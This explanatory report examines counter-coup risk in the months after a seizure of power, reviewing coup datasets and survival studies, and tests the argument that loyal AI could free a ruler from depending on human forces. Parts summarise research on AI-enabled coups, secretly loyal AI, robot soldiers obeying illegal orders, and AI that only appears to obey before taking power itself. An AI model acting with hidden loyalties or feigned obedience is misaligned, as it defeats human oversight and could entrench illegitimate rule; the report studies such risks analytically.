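# Counter-coup risk in the months after a seizure of power, and whether AI removes it

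## Coups, counter-coups and the claim that AI ends the danger

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually military officers, to remove the ruler by force or the threat of it. A counter-coup is a coup against a ruler or group that has itself recently seized power. A coup can lead to a counter-coup because almost nobody seizes a state alone. Officers bring their units, soldiers follow the officers, and other units stand aside. Afterward, all of these people still have their weapons and have just seen how a government falls, so they could use the same weapons to remove the new ruler.

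Since 2025, several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that AI could end the danger of a counter-coup. AI systems and the machines they control might do the work of soldiers, police and guards while obeying one person. A new ruler with such a force would not need anyone who could turn on them. Whether this argument holds depends partly on the history of coups and partly on forces that remain hypothetical.

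### What counts as a coup and a counter-coup

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared the definitions in 14 earlier studies and arrived at the one that most scholars now use. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the chief executive. The definition does not require deaths, and most coups are bloodless. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 Soviet coup, which deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure.

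Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments have reason to invent them as a pretext for repression. The same caution applies to counter-coups, because a new ruler who announces a foiled plot may be telling the truth or may want an excuse to arrest a rival.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 coups that removed their target, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Powell and Thyne's stricter rules yield 245 removals from 1950 to 2024, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on how leaders gain and lose office. Most of the gap probably comes from definitions, since the Cline Center also counts some popular revolts, rebel takeovers and forced resignations as coups.

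The project's codebook counts an event as a counter-coup only if members of the old regime remove the new leaders within one month. In Venezuela, for example, opponents ousted President Hugo Chávez on April 12, 2002, and a counter-coup reversed the coup the next day. Under the seven-day rule, however, the first coup counts as a failure, so there is no new ruler to overthrow, and the fastest counter-coups can therefore be missing from the data. The one-month limit also excludes later attempts, such as the one in Mali. Captain Amadou Sanogo took power there on March 22, 2012, and loyalists of the ousted president tried to bring down the interim leadership about forty days later, around May 1.

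This report uses "counter-coup" in a broader sense that includes action by the new ruler's own partners as well as by the old regime, in the third month as well as the first. The seizure group is the set of partners who carry out a takeover together, and a coup-installed ruler is one who comes to power through a coup. Consolidation is the period after a seizure in which the ruler turns initial success into dependable control.

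"Seizure" also covers the self-coup (or autogolpe, or executive coup), in which a sitting ruler illegally removes the checks on their own power, for instance by dissolving the legislature. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups from their data because the ruler is the perpetrator, not the target. Self-coups matter here because several of the AI scenarios begin with a sitting head of state. Such a ruler already has a chain of command, while a colonel who has just stormed the palace may have only a few units and some promises of support.

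Coups also differ in how much they replace. Some end a whole regime, meaning the group that rules and the rules by which it governs. Officers in Mauritania did this in 2005 when they ended the Taya government and then held elections in which they barred members of the military from running. Other coups replace only the leader, as when a junta member arrests the chairman and takes his place but leaves the junta in power. To distinguish the two, researchers need to know who the plotters were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the regime. No global dataset recorded this, so Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) built one in *Varieties of Coups D'état*. A counter-coup can be of either kind. Old-regime loyalists will usually want to restore the former order, while a partner in the seizure may want only the top job. A count of fallen regimes would miss a counter-coup that replaced only the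 leader.

New rulers can also fall in other ways. In South Korea in 1960, student protests and riots led President Syngman Rhee to resign. This was a popular uprising, because no one inside the government tried to seize power. When the FMLN rebels of El Salvador launched their first major offensive in 1981, they called on soldiers to defect, but no part of the government joined them, so Powell and Thyne treat the event as part of a civil war. Idi Amin of Uganda fell to a foreign attack in 1979, when the Tanzanian army overthrew him. Some cases are harder to classify. Iranians overthrew Mohammad Mosaddeq in 1953 with help from the CIA, and that still counts as a coup because Iranians carried it out. These distinctions matter because the argument about AI concerns armed insiders, and a ruler who is safe from their own officers could still lose a war.

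### Why rulers depend on people who can turn on them

Governments hold power through the police, the intelligence services and the military. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which these forces limit the government that commands them. First, a government that antagonises them too much, or does too much harm to the part of the population it recruits them from, risks being overthrown by them or by somebody they choose not to stop. Second, a whole organisation or a single soldier can refuse an order. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces.

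Their paper is about the slow loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states, a broader subject than coups. They see these limits as part of what ties a government to its people, but for the ruler the same limits are a constant danger. The forces can attempt their own coup. They can also defect, which here means that a unit refuses to defend the ruler or joins the other side, without necessarily starting a coup itself.

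A coup leader's dependence on the wider military begins during the seizure. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led a coup attempt that failed because he could not win support throughout the military. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how such support forms. Soldiers from the same army do not want to kill each other, so which side they join depends mainly on which one they expect to win. A plotter with a tenth of the army can therefore succeed by taking the radio station and some important buildings and announcing that the senior generals have already agreed. If nobody contradicts the announcement, the rest of the army acts as if it were true, and the claimed support soon becomes real.

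This kind of support can be weak. Soldiers who dislike the new ruler may obey because they think everyone else will, and that belief can change as quickly as it formed. A second plotter can exploit this just as the first did, for example by taking a radio station.

Military force also does not guarantee that a government keeps power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that met such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic one. Its soldiers belonged to the society that had stopped cooperating, and the country could not function well without that cooperation. Davidson says very powerful AI would change this, because a ruler might then use it to replace the people who refuse to cooperate.

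### The case for an unusually stable ruler

The main statement of this view is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Most of the paper is about how a small group could use AI to seize power and how companies and governments could prevent that. The claim about what comes afterwards takes up only a few sentences, but it starts from the same premise, that even dictators today rely on others. They need military personnel, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI would make it technically feasible to replace these people with systems loyal to one person or a small group.

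Davidson and his co-authors use the term "singular loyalty" for AI that openly and by design obeys a particular person or small group. They treat secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the apparent master, as a separate risk. Before a coup, singular loyalty would remove the need to persuade soldiers, so one person might carry out a takeover with no human support. After a coup, it would make strikes and civil disobedience less effective, because AI workers could replace the people who stopped work.

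The next step bears on counter-coups because a coup leader who might begin with human supporters could later replace all of them, including the closest allies, with loyal AI. The expected result is an "unprecedentedly stable and unaccountable grip on power". Davidson says on the podcast that once such people seize control, "they just hang onto control." Coup leaders could rule indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals far into the future.

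These claims depend on AI surpassing the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and running robots that can fully replace human soldiers. AI was far less capable than this when the report appeared in April 2025. The claims also depend on governments and militaries deploying such systems.

Singular loyalty is not the default either. Forethought expects pressure to make military AI follow the law, but says it might fail because leaders will push for obedience, rules for ambiguous orders are hard to write, and a crisis can rush deployment. In one of its scenarios, a military buys robot soldiers amid rising tension with a rival power. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots carry out illegal orders.

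The report allows one exception to stability. If the AI only appears to obey, a coup might succeed for a time, until the AI systems take power for themselves.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast technological progress would bring, makes a similar claim. Dictators now need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can abandon or overthrow a leader who disappoints them. A totally loyal automated army and police force would end that need. The paper adds that a regime can hardly ensure that its human supporters never waver, but it could preserve an AI's loyalties by storing and copying them, much as religions have kept their scriptures unchanged for centuries. Better surveillance could also help expose coup plotters.

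This is not quite independent support, since the paper refers readers to work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for more on the subject. The paper also warns that automated militaries, though they could protect a ruler from overthrow, could make coups more likely, because someone might take them over through political subversion, hidden instructions or hacking.

Kulveit and colleagues write that, "if successfully controlled", AI systems do not form independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Their version of the claim therefore depends heavily on whether the systems can be controlled.

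No ruler has yet used machines to replace the people who helped them seize power. With no real cases to examine, the argument can be judged only by whether each of its steps is sound.

### The argument in five premises

None of these works sets out each step of the argument as it applies to counter-coups. The force they describe, called AI-run security here, is one in which AI systems and the machines they control replace all or most soldiers, police, guards and surveillance staff. The claim that such a force ends the danger depends on five premises.

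1. New rulers face a serious early risk of counter-coup.
2. That risk comes from armed people on whom the ruler depends.
3. AI can do those people's work.
4. The AI obeys the ruler and nobody else.
5. The replacement is complete before anyone can mount a counter-coup.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical claims about past rulers, so researchers can check them against records of coups. Premise 1 is less obviously true than it looks, since some evidence suggests that rulers installed by coups are unusually safe at first.

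Premises 3 and 4 depend on future AI systems. Premise 3 concerns what those systems can do and premise 4 concerns who controls them, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other. Premise 4 is stricter than Forethought's wording, which allows for loyalty to a small group. The stricter version is necessary because a group can split, and a ruler can safely dismiss close allies only if the systems do not also obey them.

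Premise 5 combines a historical claim about how quickly counter-coups come with a forecast of how fast a ruler could build and deploy an automated force. The premise is needed because a leader who begins with human supporters and replaces them only after the coup still depends on them in the meantime. The word "complete" also matters, because a mostly automated army might still contain enough soldiers for a coup. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

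The argument fails differently depending on which premise is false. If premise 1 is false, AI has little danger to remove. If premise 2 is false, the ruler will have replaced people who were never the main threat. If premise 3 is false, the ruler still depends on human soldiers. If premise 5 is false, the ruler depends on them for a while, possibly throughout the months after the seizure of power. If premise 4 is false, the ruler may have no disloyal soldiers left but still face an army that someone else controls.

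## Whether new rulers are most at risk in their first months

Premise 1 is that new rulers face a serious early risk of counter-coup. Political scientists disagree about this. Some have found that a successful coup makes further coups more likely for years. Others have found that coup-installed rulers are, for a while, harder to remove than other new dictators. Both findings can be true, because the first is about countries and the second is about individual rulers. Most of the evidence is also yearly, so it is poorly suited to testing a premise about months.

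### How researchers measure the danger

Researchers estimate the hazard, which is the chance that a ruler who has survived to the start of a given period falls during it. Suppose 100 rulers take power, 10 fall in the first year and 9 fall in the second. The hazard is 10% in both years, because only 90 rulers remained at the start of the second. Ruling did not become safer in the second year, even though fewer rulers fell.

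Many rulers retire, die of natural causes or are still in office when the data end. Survival studies include these rulers until that point, then drop them without recording an overthrow. Statisticians call this censoring, and it lets the studies use the years these rulers survived without guessing whether someone would have overthrown them later.

Researchers also have to decide which exits to count, because a study that pools them all mixes lost elections with coups. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, argues that regular removals, which follow a country's rules, and irregular removals, which involve force or the threat of it, come from different political processes, so he estimates their hazards separately. About 8% of leaders who lost office in a regular way suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those who lost it irregularly. Premise 1 concerns only irregular removals by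 armed insiders.

To compare different kinds of rulers, researchers use regression models. A logit model can take one row of data for each ruler in each year and estimate how the country's income, the presence of a ruling party or the ruler's way of taking power changes the odds of a fall in that year. A Cox model uses the exact length of each tenure. It assumes that

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx),

where h(t) is the hazard after time t in office, h₀(t) is a baseline shared by all rulers, x is a characteristic such as having entered through a coup, and β is the estimated effect of that characteristic. The quantity exp(β) is called the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means twice the danger at every point in the tenure.

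A basic Cox model assumes that taking power by coup changes a ruler's risk by the same proportion at every point in their tenure. It can show that coup-installed rulers are in more danger overall, but not that they start out safer than other rulers and become less safe later. To detect that pattern, the researcher has to let the effect of the coup change over time.

### Evidence that coups lead to more coups

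The classic study is *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), in which John Londregan and Keith Poole analysed 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Poor countries have more coups, and coups might also make countries poorer, so a series of coups in one country could simply reflect its poverty. Londregan and Poole therefore estimated the two relationships together. They found that low income made coups more likely, but that a past coup also raised the risk of another, a pattern called the "coup trap". *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023) quotes their estimate that this effect lasts up to six years.

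Philip Roessler (2011) makes a similar claim about African rulers. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) summarises his argument: leaders who seize power by force make enemies in the process, so they face a higher threat of coups than other leaders and exclude rivals to reduce it.

Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle found in *Of Time and Power* (1991) that leaders become less likely to lose power the longer they have held it. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) offers one explanation for this pattern in dictatorships. A dictator who survives the early contests with powerful allies can gradually take power from them, until they can no longer credibly threaten a coup.

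Rulers who enter power irregularly are more likely than others to leave it irregularly. Zhu (2024), in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, cites figures for 1945 to 2015 from Archigos, a dataset of political leaders. Of the 308 leaders who entered irregularly, 158 (about half) also left irregularly. Of the 1,472 who entered regularly, 213 (14.5%) left irregularly. However, many leaders in the regular group governed democracies, where coups are rare. The figures also cover whole tenures, so an overthrow in the twentieth year counts the same as one in the second month.

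The same problem affects Zhu's comparison of average tenures. Coup-installed rulers lasted about 5.4 years on average, while rulers who illegitimately extended their own time in office, the one type of self-coup Zhu studies, lasted about 10.8 years after doing so. The difference suggests that coup-installed rulers are in greater danger, but an average cannot show when the danger comes. The mean would be 5.4 years if every ruler faced a steady risk of about 1.5% a month, or if half fell after six months and the other half lasted a little over ten years.

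Zhu's later dissertation, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, revises the averages to about 6.6 years after a coup and 9.4 after a self-coup, which shrinks the gap from more than five years to less than three. A basic Cox model gives coup-installed rulers a hazard ratio of 1.77 relative to leaders who entered by regular means. In the preferred model, which updates economic and political conditions over time, the ratio is 1.26 and not statistically significant. That model also shows no significant difference between rulers installed by coups and those who carried out self-coups.

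These models may understate the effect of a coup because they adjust for the type of regime. Leaders of military regimes have about three times the hazard of leaders in dominant-party regimes, and coups often create military regimes. A more serious problem for premise 1 is that the dissertation excludes every ruler who lasted less than 180 days. Zhu excludes them because they never consolidated power and would inflate the estimated danger of entering through a coup. That makes sense in a study of long-term survival, but it removes the rulers who fell in their first months.

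### Evidence that coup-installed rulers start out safer

Sudduth tested more directly whether the risk is high early on, using data on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Each row of her data covers one leader in one year and records whether a coup removed that leader. She adjusted for income, military spending, the type of dictatorship, the presence of a party and whether the leader had already survived a failed coup. She also allowed the effect of having taken power in a coup to vary with time in office.

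Sudduth found that the risk of removal by coup starts low and then rises for rulers installed by a coup, while for other dictators it starts high and then falls. The coefficients of her simplest model imply that, in the first year, the odds that a coup removes a coup-installed ruler are about a third of the odds for another dictator in similar circumstances. They are about half in the second year and two-thirds in the third, and the two groups' odds become equal between the fifth and sixth years. The difference is statistically significant only during the first three years in office.

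Isabel Perón of Argentina shows how exposed an heir can be. She was Juan Perón's wife, vice president and clear successor, but she faced several coup attempts and lost power in less than two years (Sudduth and Bell 2018, *The Rise Predicts the Fall*). Her succession had not shown how many people would fight for her, whereas a successful coup gives some evidence of support for the new ruler. Sudduth argues that this evidence is why challengers hold back at first after a coup.

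Perhaps coup-installed rulers are safe only because they remove dangerous officers at once. If so, Roessler's account would be right about the initial threat, and Sudduth's data would show the risk that remained after the ruler had dealt with it. Sudduth partly addresses this by adding military purges to the model, and the early advantage of coup-installed rulers stays about the same size. But a yearly variable cannot capture the effect of a few arrests in the first week, so the objection is not fully answered.

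"Safer" is also a relative term. In Sudduth's model, an otherwise typical dictator's predicted risk of removal by coup is at most about 2.5% a year, regardless of how the dictator came to power. But the odds of removal are about nine times as high for a dictator without a party as for a similar dictator with one. A junta that has just banned all parties could therefore be safer than other regimes without parties and still be in considerable danger.

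### A dangerous country and a safer ruler

Londregan and Poole ask whether a country that has had a coup is likely to have another. Sudduth asks whether a dictator who took power through a coup is more likely to fall than one who did not. Both findings can be true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly risk of a coup is 1% in countries without a recent one. In a country that has just had a coup, the risk is 3% under the ruler it installed and would be 9% under a successor who took over peacefully. The coup has raised the country's risk under either ruler, yet the coup-installed ruler faces a third of the successor's risk.

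Sudduth's own results show a sign of this pattern. Bolivia had more removals by coup than any other country in her data, and some of her models account for it separately. In those models, the odds of removal in Bolivia are about fifty times those in otherwise similar countries, and the first-year odds for coup-installed rulers drop from about a third of those for other dictators to about a fifth. Part of the risk that seemed to come from taking power in a coup therefore came from ruling Bolivia.

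The coup trap can also involve several rulers in turn. In Ghana, Jerry Rawlings seized power in 1979, handed it to an elected government within months, and overthrew that government at the end of 1981. This was Ghana's second successful coup in less than three years, but it removed an elected government, not a ruler installed by a coup.

Rawlings suppressed three further coup attempts in Ghana after his second coup, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. Sudduth's measure counts only successful removals, so it does not distinguish a ruler who defeats three coups from one whom nobody challenges. *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the number of failed and successful coups since 1950 at more than 490. Powell and Thyne's rules give 245 successful removals, which suggests that roughly half of all attempts fail.

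Sudduth's explanation implies that early coup attempts should also be less common, since officers who expect to fail have reason to wait, but she does not test this. New rulers could therefore be unlikely to lose power in their first year and still face frightening attempts to remove them. Having just put down a mutiny would give a ruler good reason to want soldiers who cannot rebel.

### Danger from inside and outside the ruling group

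Sudduth and Bell help explain the disagreement by separating the kinds of people who remove rulers. They studied 773 leaders of non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016, all of whom held power for at least a week, and excluded 93 from the main analysis as placeholders. Of the 773, 108 took power in coups that changed the regime and 95 in reshuffling coups, which replaced the leader but kept the regime.

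The study sorts exits in a similar way. People outside the ruling group can remove a ruler through a regime-changing coup, a rebellion or mass protest. Members of the group can do so through a reshuffling coup or a legal manoeuvre such as impeachment. Anyone not in the ruling group counts as an outsider, which may include a colonel in a distant garrison who serves in the ruler's army. The statistical model estimates the yearly chances of these exits, as well as those of assassination or foreign overthrow, resignation, natural death and staying in power.

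Rulers who had replaced an entire regime, whether by coup, rebellion or protest, were much less likely than other dictators to fall to outsiders early on. This advantage faded after eight or nine years. They had no detectable early advantage against members of their own ruling group. Reshuffling coups gave new rulers no clear early protection from either outsiders or insiders.

The lack of a detectable advantage against insiders is weak evidence that none exists, because the estimate is imprecise. For rulers who entered through a regime-changing coup, the first-year odds of removal by insiders could plausibly be anywhere from a third to twice the odds for a ruler who entered by regular succession.

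The change over time is clearer and bears directly on premise 1. For rulers who had replaced a regime, the odds of removal by insiders fall the longer they stay in office. The coefficients imply that by the fifth year these odds are less than half their first-year level. The odds of removal by outsiders almost triple over the same period. Both trends are statistically significant.

For these rulers, the danger from their own partners is greatest at the beginning, while the danger from everyone else starts low and grows. A study that combines the two can find a low total risk at first, even when the danger from partners is at its highest. This may partly explain the result of Sudduth's earlier study, although the two studies differ in the years they cover and in how they group the rulers.

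These partners are the close allies whom AI would supposedly let a ruler dismiss. If they are most dangerous early, premise 1 is true for them, even though it is false for many officers who played no part in the seizure.

### How a falling hazard can mislead

The hazard, or monthly risk of overthrow, can fall across a group of rulers even if no ruler becomes safer over time. Suppose 100 rulers take power on the same day. Forty have weak support and a constant 10% chance of being overthrown each month, while the other sixty have strong support and a constant 1% chance. In the first month, about 4 of the weak rulers and 0.6 of the strong ones fall, so the hazard for the whole group is 4.6%. The group's hazard then declines because the weak rulers are overthrown faster, so strong rulers make up a growing share of those still in power.

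The weak rulers fall faster, so they make up a shrinking share of those who remain.

| Months since taking power | Weak rulers left | Strong rulers left | Hazard in the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 4.6% |
| 6 | 21 | 56 | 3.5% |
| 12 | 11 | 53 | 2.6% |
| 24 | 3 | 47 | 1.6% |

After a year, the group's average monthly risk has dropped by almost half, but only because most of the weak rulers are gone. Each weak ruler who remains still faces a 10% risk every month, and each strong ruler still faces 1%.

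Real data probably contain a good deal of this sorting. More than a third of all coups since 1950 took place in just ten countries, and rulers surely differ in ways that no dataset records. Statisticians can add a term, often called frailty, for these hidden differences, but they have to assume something about how the differences are distributed.

Rulers with treacherous partners may fall early, leaving behind those whose partners were loyal from the start. This sorting could partly explain the declining hazard that Bienen and van de Walle found and the falling risk from insiders in Sudduth and Bell's data, so it weakens those findings more than the rest of the evidence above.

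Sorting cannot explain the rising risk that Sudduth found for coup-installed rulers. It lowers a group's risk, because the most vulnerable members leave first. If the group's risk rises anyway, the risk of many individual rulers must have risen too, and on average by more than the group's. This is a point in favour of Sudduth's finding.

The distinction matters for a ruler who plans to replace soldiers with machines. If time in office itself makes rulers safer, AI-run security would be most valuable at the start. If sorting explains the pattern, a weak ruler who has survived a year is in as much danger as on the first day and would need the machines just as much.

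### What yearly data hide

Yearly records can hide large differences in risk between months. A ruler who faces a 4% risk in each of the first three months and none in the next nine has an 11.5% chance of falling within the year, while one who faces a 1% risk every month has an 11.4% chance. The two look almost identical in yearly data, although premise 1 fits the first much better than the second.

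Datasets organised by calendar year can also make first-year risk look lower than it is. If a ruler takes power in October and is still there at the end of December, such a dataset may record a year survived after only three months of rule. If coups are spread evenly over the year, a new ruler's first row covers about six months on average. The error affects all new rulers, so it is a smaller problem for comparisons between coup-installed rulers and others than for the claim that a coup-installed ruler's risk starts low and then rises.

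Some rulers gain and lose power within the same calendar year, and how a study treats them could change its result. The main text of Sudduth's article gives no rule for them. Each observation in her data is one leader in one year, so the data could include two rulers of the same country in one year. *Purging Militaries* describes a later and larger version of the dataset that assigns events to the right leader when several rule in one year, but it does not say whether the original did.

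Sudduth's analysis may also omit the year in which each ruler took power. She measures tenure as the logarithm of the number of years since then. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so she must either count the year of entry as year one or leave it out. If she leaves it out, rulers who fell within that year disappear from the analysis. Her removal models use at most 2,805 of the dataset's 3,200 leader-years. Missing economic data could explain much of the difference, but the main text does not break it down.

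Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule also excludes some early falls. Sudduth takes her list of successful coups from their data, so her measure of risk leaves out some of the weakest new rulers. This makes the survivors look safer in their first weeks.

From August 2020 to August 2023, soldiers carried out nine successful coups: two in Mali, two in Burkina Faso, and one each in Myanmar, Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon. This count excludes Chad, where the army installed the president's son after the president died in 2021. Two of the nine were followed by another successful coup within a year, in Mali after nine months and in Burkina Faso after eight. The juntas that took power in those second coups each announced within a year that they had foiled a further attempt, though such announcements deserve caution.

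Two out of nine is 22%, far above Sudduth's predicted risk for a typical dictator, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 60%. Apart from Myanmar's, the coups also came in a cluster within one region, so the nine cases are hardly independent. The officers who took power in Mali in 2020 installed an interim president, and their own leader removed him in 2021, so the first Mali case counts as the fall of a coup-installed ruler only if that president had ever really ruled.

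### What can be said about months

The evidence suggests that in the first year or so, a ruler who has just replaced a whole regime is relatively safe from people outside the new ruling group but in more danger from partners than later on. That danger may decline partly because the most vulnerable rulers have already been removed. A dictator who inherits power or is appointed starts with a higher risk of removal by coup than one who seized it. AI-run security might therefore be more useful in the first months to an heir or appointee than to a coup leader.

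None of these studies shows whether the second month is more dangerous than the eleventh. The claim that counter-coup risk peaks in the first weeks is based on individual cases or on a theory of how coups work. The data also do not support the opposite claim, that rulers installed by coups have several quiet months in which to build a new security force, because a ruler could face high risk in the first month and still have a low risk for the year as a whole.

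*When to Expect a Coup D'État?* tests 66 proposed causes of coups using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, which shows that monthly analysis is possible. But it analyzes countries, so it does not follow each new ruler from the day of the seizure. Powell and Thyne record the exact date of each coup, and the Archigos dataset records when leaders enter and leave office. Researchers could combine the two to estimate a new ruler's risk of a counter-coup in each month after the seizure, count failed attempts along with successful ones, and separate attacks by the ruler's partners from attacks by other officers.

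## Rival factions among those who seized power

A new ruler's partners are dangerous for the same reasons that made them useful. They have shown that they will overthrow a ruler, and many of them command forces of their own. They may have agreed on how to share power, but once the old government is gone, no court or superior can enforce the agreement.

Officers who rule together often remove each other. In *Military Rule*, a review of research on governments led by officers, Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) report that military regimes lose their leaders more often than other autocracies, and that fellow officers carry out most of the removals. By "military regime" they mean rule by a group of officers who can limit the leader, not rule by a single strongman. Such regimes also collapse sooner than other autocracies, even though they control the weapons and have a chain of command. These comparisons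 cover whole periods of rule, so they do not show how much of the danger comes in the first months.

### Promises that officers cannot keep

The obvious solution is a bargain in which the ruler shares offices, money and decisions with the partners, and they refrain from a coup. This works only if each side believes the other will keep the bargain.

In Chile, General Augusto Pinochet broke an agreement to share power with the other military chiefs. After the 1973 coup, the chiefs of the armed forces formed a junta in which each had one vote, decisions had to be unanimous and the chairmanship was supposed to rotate. Pinochet, the army chief, took the first turn as chairman. Goldring and Matthews recount that he then pressed the others to give up rotation and replaced unanimity with majority rule. The air force chief, Gustavo Leigh, objected, and rumours spread that airmen were planning a coup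 to make him president. Pinochet expelled him from both the junta and the air force. Leigh's support from a whole branch of the military was not enough to hold Pinochet to the agreement.

Much research on dictatorship has focused on the ruler's unreliable promise to share. In *Dictatorial Survival Strategies in Challenging Conditions*, a chapter of a book on how dictatorships work, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) argue that when many supporters have weapons, their promise to support the ruler is usually less reliable than the ruler's promise to share. Armed supporters can punish a ruler who stops sharing, which makes the ruler's promise fairly believable. A military ruler can make it more believable by retiring from active duty and so giving up control over promotions and postings.

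The supporters' promise to back the ruler is harder to believe because a general in the junta may sincerely intend to keep it but be unable to guarantee that the colonels and captains below will do the same. Some of these officers may stage what Geddes and her co-authors call a rogue coup, by a faction that the rest of the armed forces could defeat but probably will not, because units tend to go along with whoever makes a convincing first move. Groups of fewer than twenty men have occasionally succeeded.

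A ruler cannot end the threat from rival factions by sharing more money and offices, because both are limited and satisfying one faction eventually means taking something from another. If sharing does not make the ruler safer, the ruler does better to stop sharing and spend the money on protection. Doing so gives partners who would have kept their word a reason to rebel.

Rival army factions repeatedly overthrew each other in Benin in the 1960s. In 1965 the army had only 1,700 men, with most of the officers from the south and most of the enlisted men from the north. Officers took power that year, and mid-ranking officers from a different ethnic group overthrew them in 1967. The new rulers appointed an ethnically balanced cabinet, gave captains, lieutenants and even sergeants places in the leadership, and promoted some northerners. Another faction removed them two years later. A collective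 leadership then tried to reunite the army, failed, and returned power to civilians in 1970. These rulers shared power, but the officers they included could not restrain the ones who wanted more.

The problem is less severe in a disciplined army. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) argues that commanders of professional forces can make credible promises of support as well as credible threats, so power-sharing can last. In Turkey, for instance, General Kenan Evren and the heads of the armed services seized power together in 1980 and ruled together until the 1983 elections.

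Factions can also help a ruler. Kaire (2022) argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* that elites who lack cohesion can lose their influence over a dictator even where power is widely shared. The group that seized power can therefore be too divided to restrain the ruler and still contain one faction capable of a coup.

### Parties as a counterweight

Major Mathieu Kérékou, who took power in Benin in 1972, also began by consulting the military factions, and he survived several coup attempts in his first two years. In 1974 he started to build a political party and put six close friends in charge of it. With the party's support, he gradually moved his most dangerous rivals out of posts from which they could launch a coup, and he kept control until 1990.

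An unarmed party can protect a ruler from armed men because officers prefer coups that nobody opposes. The party can fill the streets with supporters, and soldiers may refuse an order to fire on them. Its members also watch for plots, since their jobs and privileges depend on the ruler.

Geddes and colleagues expected rulers with divided armies to create political parties more often. They had no direct measure of factions, so they used the ruler's rank. In a disciplined army, junior officers who stage a coup hand power to a senior officer. If a captain keeps it, discipline has probably broken down. Among 135 first rulers of regimes that had come to power by force, two-thirds of the low-ranking officers created a party, compared with just over a quarter of the middle- and high-ranking ones. Rank is a rough measure, since captains may differ from generals in other ways, such as ideology. But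 the researchers' prediction also fits the case of General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla of Colombia, whose army was fairly united. When he proposed a new party in the 1950s, more than a hundred angry officers confronted him, and he dropped the idea.

Dictatorships without a party broke down at an average rate of 10.1% a year, against 4.5% for those that created one after the seizure. Coup attempts succeeded about 29% of the time in regimes that never had a party and 22% of the time in those that created one. Some of this difference probably has other causes. Rulers who created parties were also three times as likely to set up paramilitary forces to protect themselves, and rulers who fell within the first few months had no time to create a party. Among 67 leaders who created one, the risk of a coup was also lower afterwards than before, and comparing the same leaders over time avoids part of this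 problem. But in the broader models, the effect on coups is statistically weak.

The new parties seem to protect rulers mainly from their partners. They are associated with fewer reshuffling coups but not with fewer coups that end the regime. The Loop's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow* draws a similar distinction for nominally democratic institutions in general, and reports that more than 62% of coups between 1946 and 2010 changed the regime. A party also comes too late to protect a ruler in the first months. Kérékou did not start his for two years, and had to survive until then through luck or skill.

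### Which partners new rulers purge

A ruler can also remove dangerous partners. Goldring and Matthews studied which partners rulers chose to remove, using data from 1948 to 2000 on 289 members of 32 juntas, cabinets and other ruling bodies created by regime-changing coups.

They expected rulers to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of a purge. Purging an officer deprives the ruler of help in resisting popular uprisings and foreign enemies. Purging a key plotter, meaning someone who had a major part in planning or carrying out the coup, brings a larger benefit, because that person has already helped to overthrow one government. They counted someone as purged only if the ruler expelled them from the ruling body and they lost every other powerful post. By that strict standard, rulers purged 31 of the 289. In the table, "officer" includes people who had recently held leading posts in the police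 or other security services.

| Member of the ruling body | Number | Purged |
|---|---|---|
| Officer, key plotter | 82 | 14 (17%) |
| Officer, not a key plotter | 114 | 4 (4%) |
| Civilian, key plotter | 9 | 1 (11%) |
| Civilian, not a key plotter | 84 | 12 (14%) |

Rulers purged 14% of civilians and 9% of officers, but they purged officers who had been key plotters almost five times as often as other officers. The gap is wider in a model that adjusts for factors such as time in office, failed coups and how far the ruler had concentrated power. In that model, an officer who was a key plotter has about a 6.4% chance of being purged in a given year, compared with about 0.5% for other officers.

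Goldring and Matthews predicted that civilian key plotters would suffer most, but the data do not support this. The data include only nine such plotters, five of them from Czechoslovakia, where communist ministers carried out the 1948 coup and then ruled through their party. Another was Hafizullah Amin of Afghanistan. President Nur Muhammad Taraki failed to purge him after their 1978 coup, and Amin had Taraki killed the following year.

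The main comparison rests on few cases, since only four officers in the second row lost their places. The researchers also chose the 32 bodies partly for the quality of their records, although dropping any one of them makes little difference. A more basic limit is that a purge shows whom the ruler feared, or dared to remove, and not who was plotting. The figures therefore support premise 2, that the danger comes from armed people the ruler depends on, only to the extent that rulers judged their partners correctly.

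### Iraq, Mali and Burkina Faso

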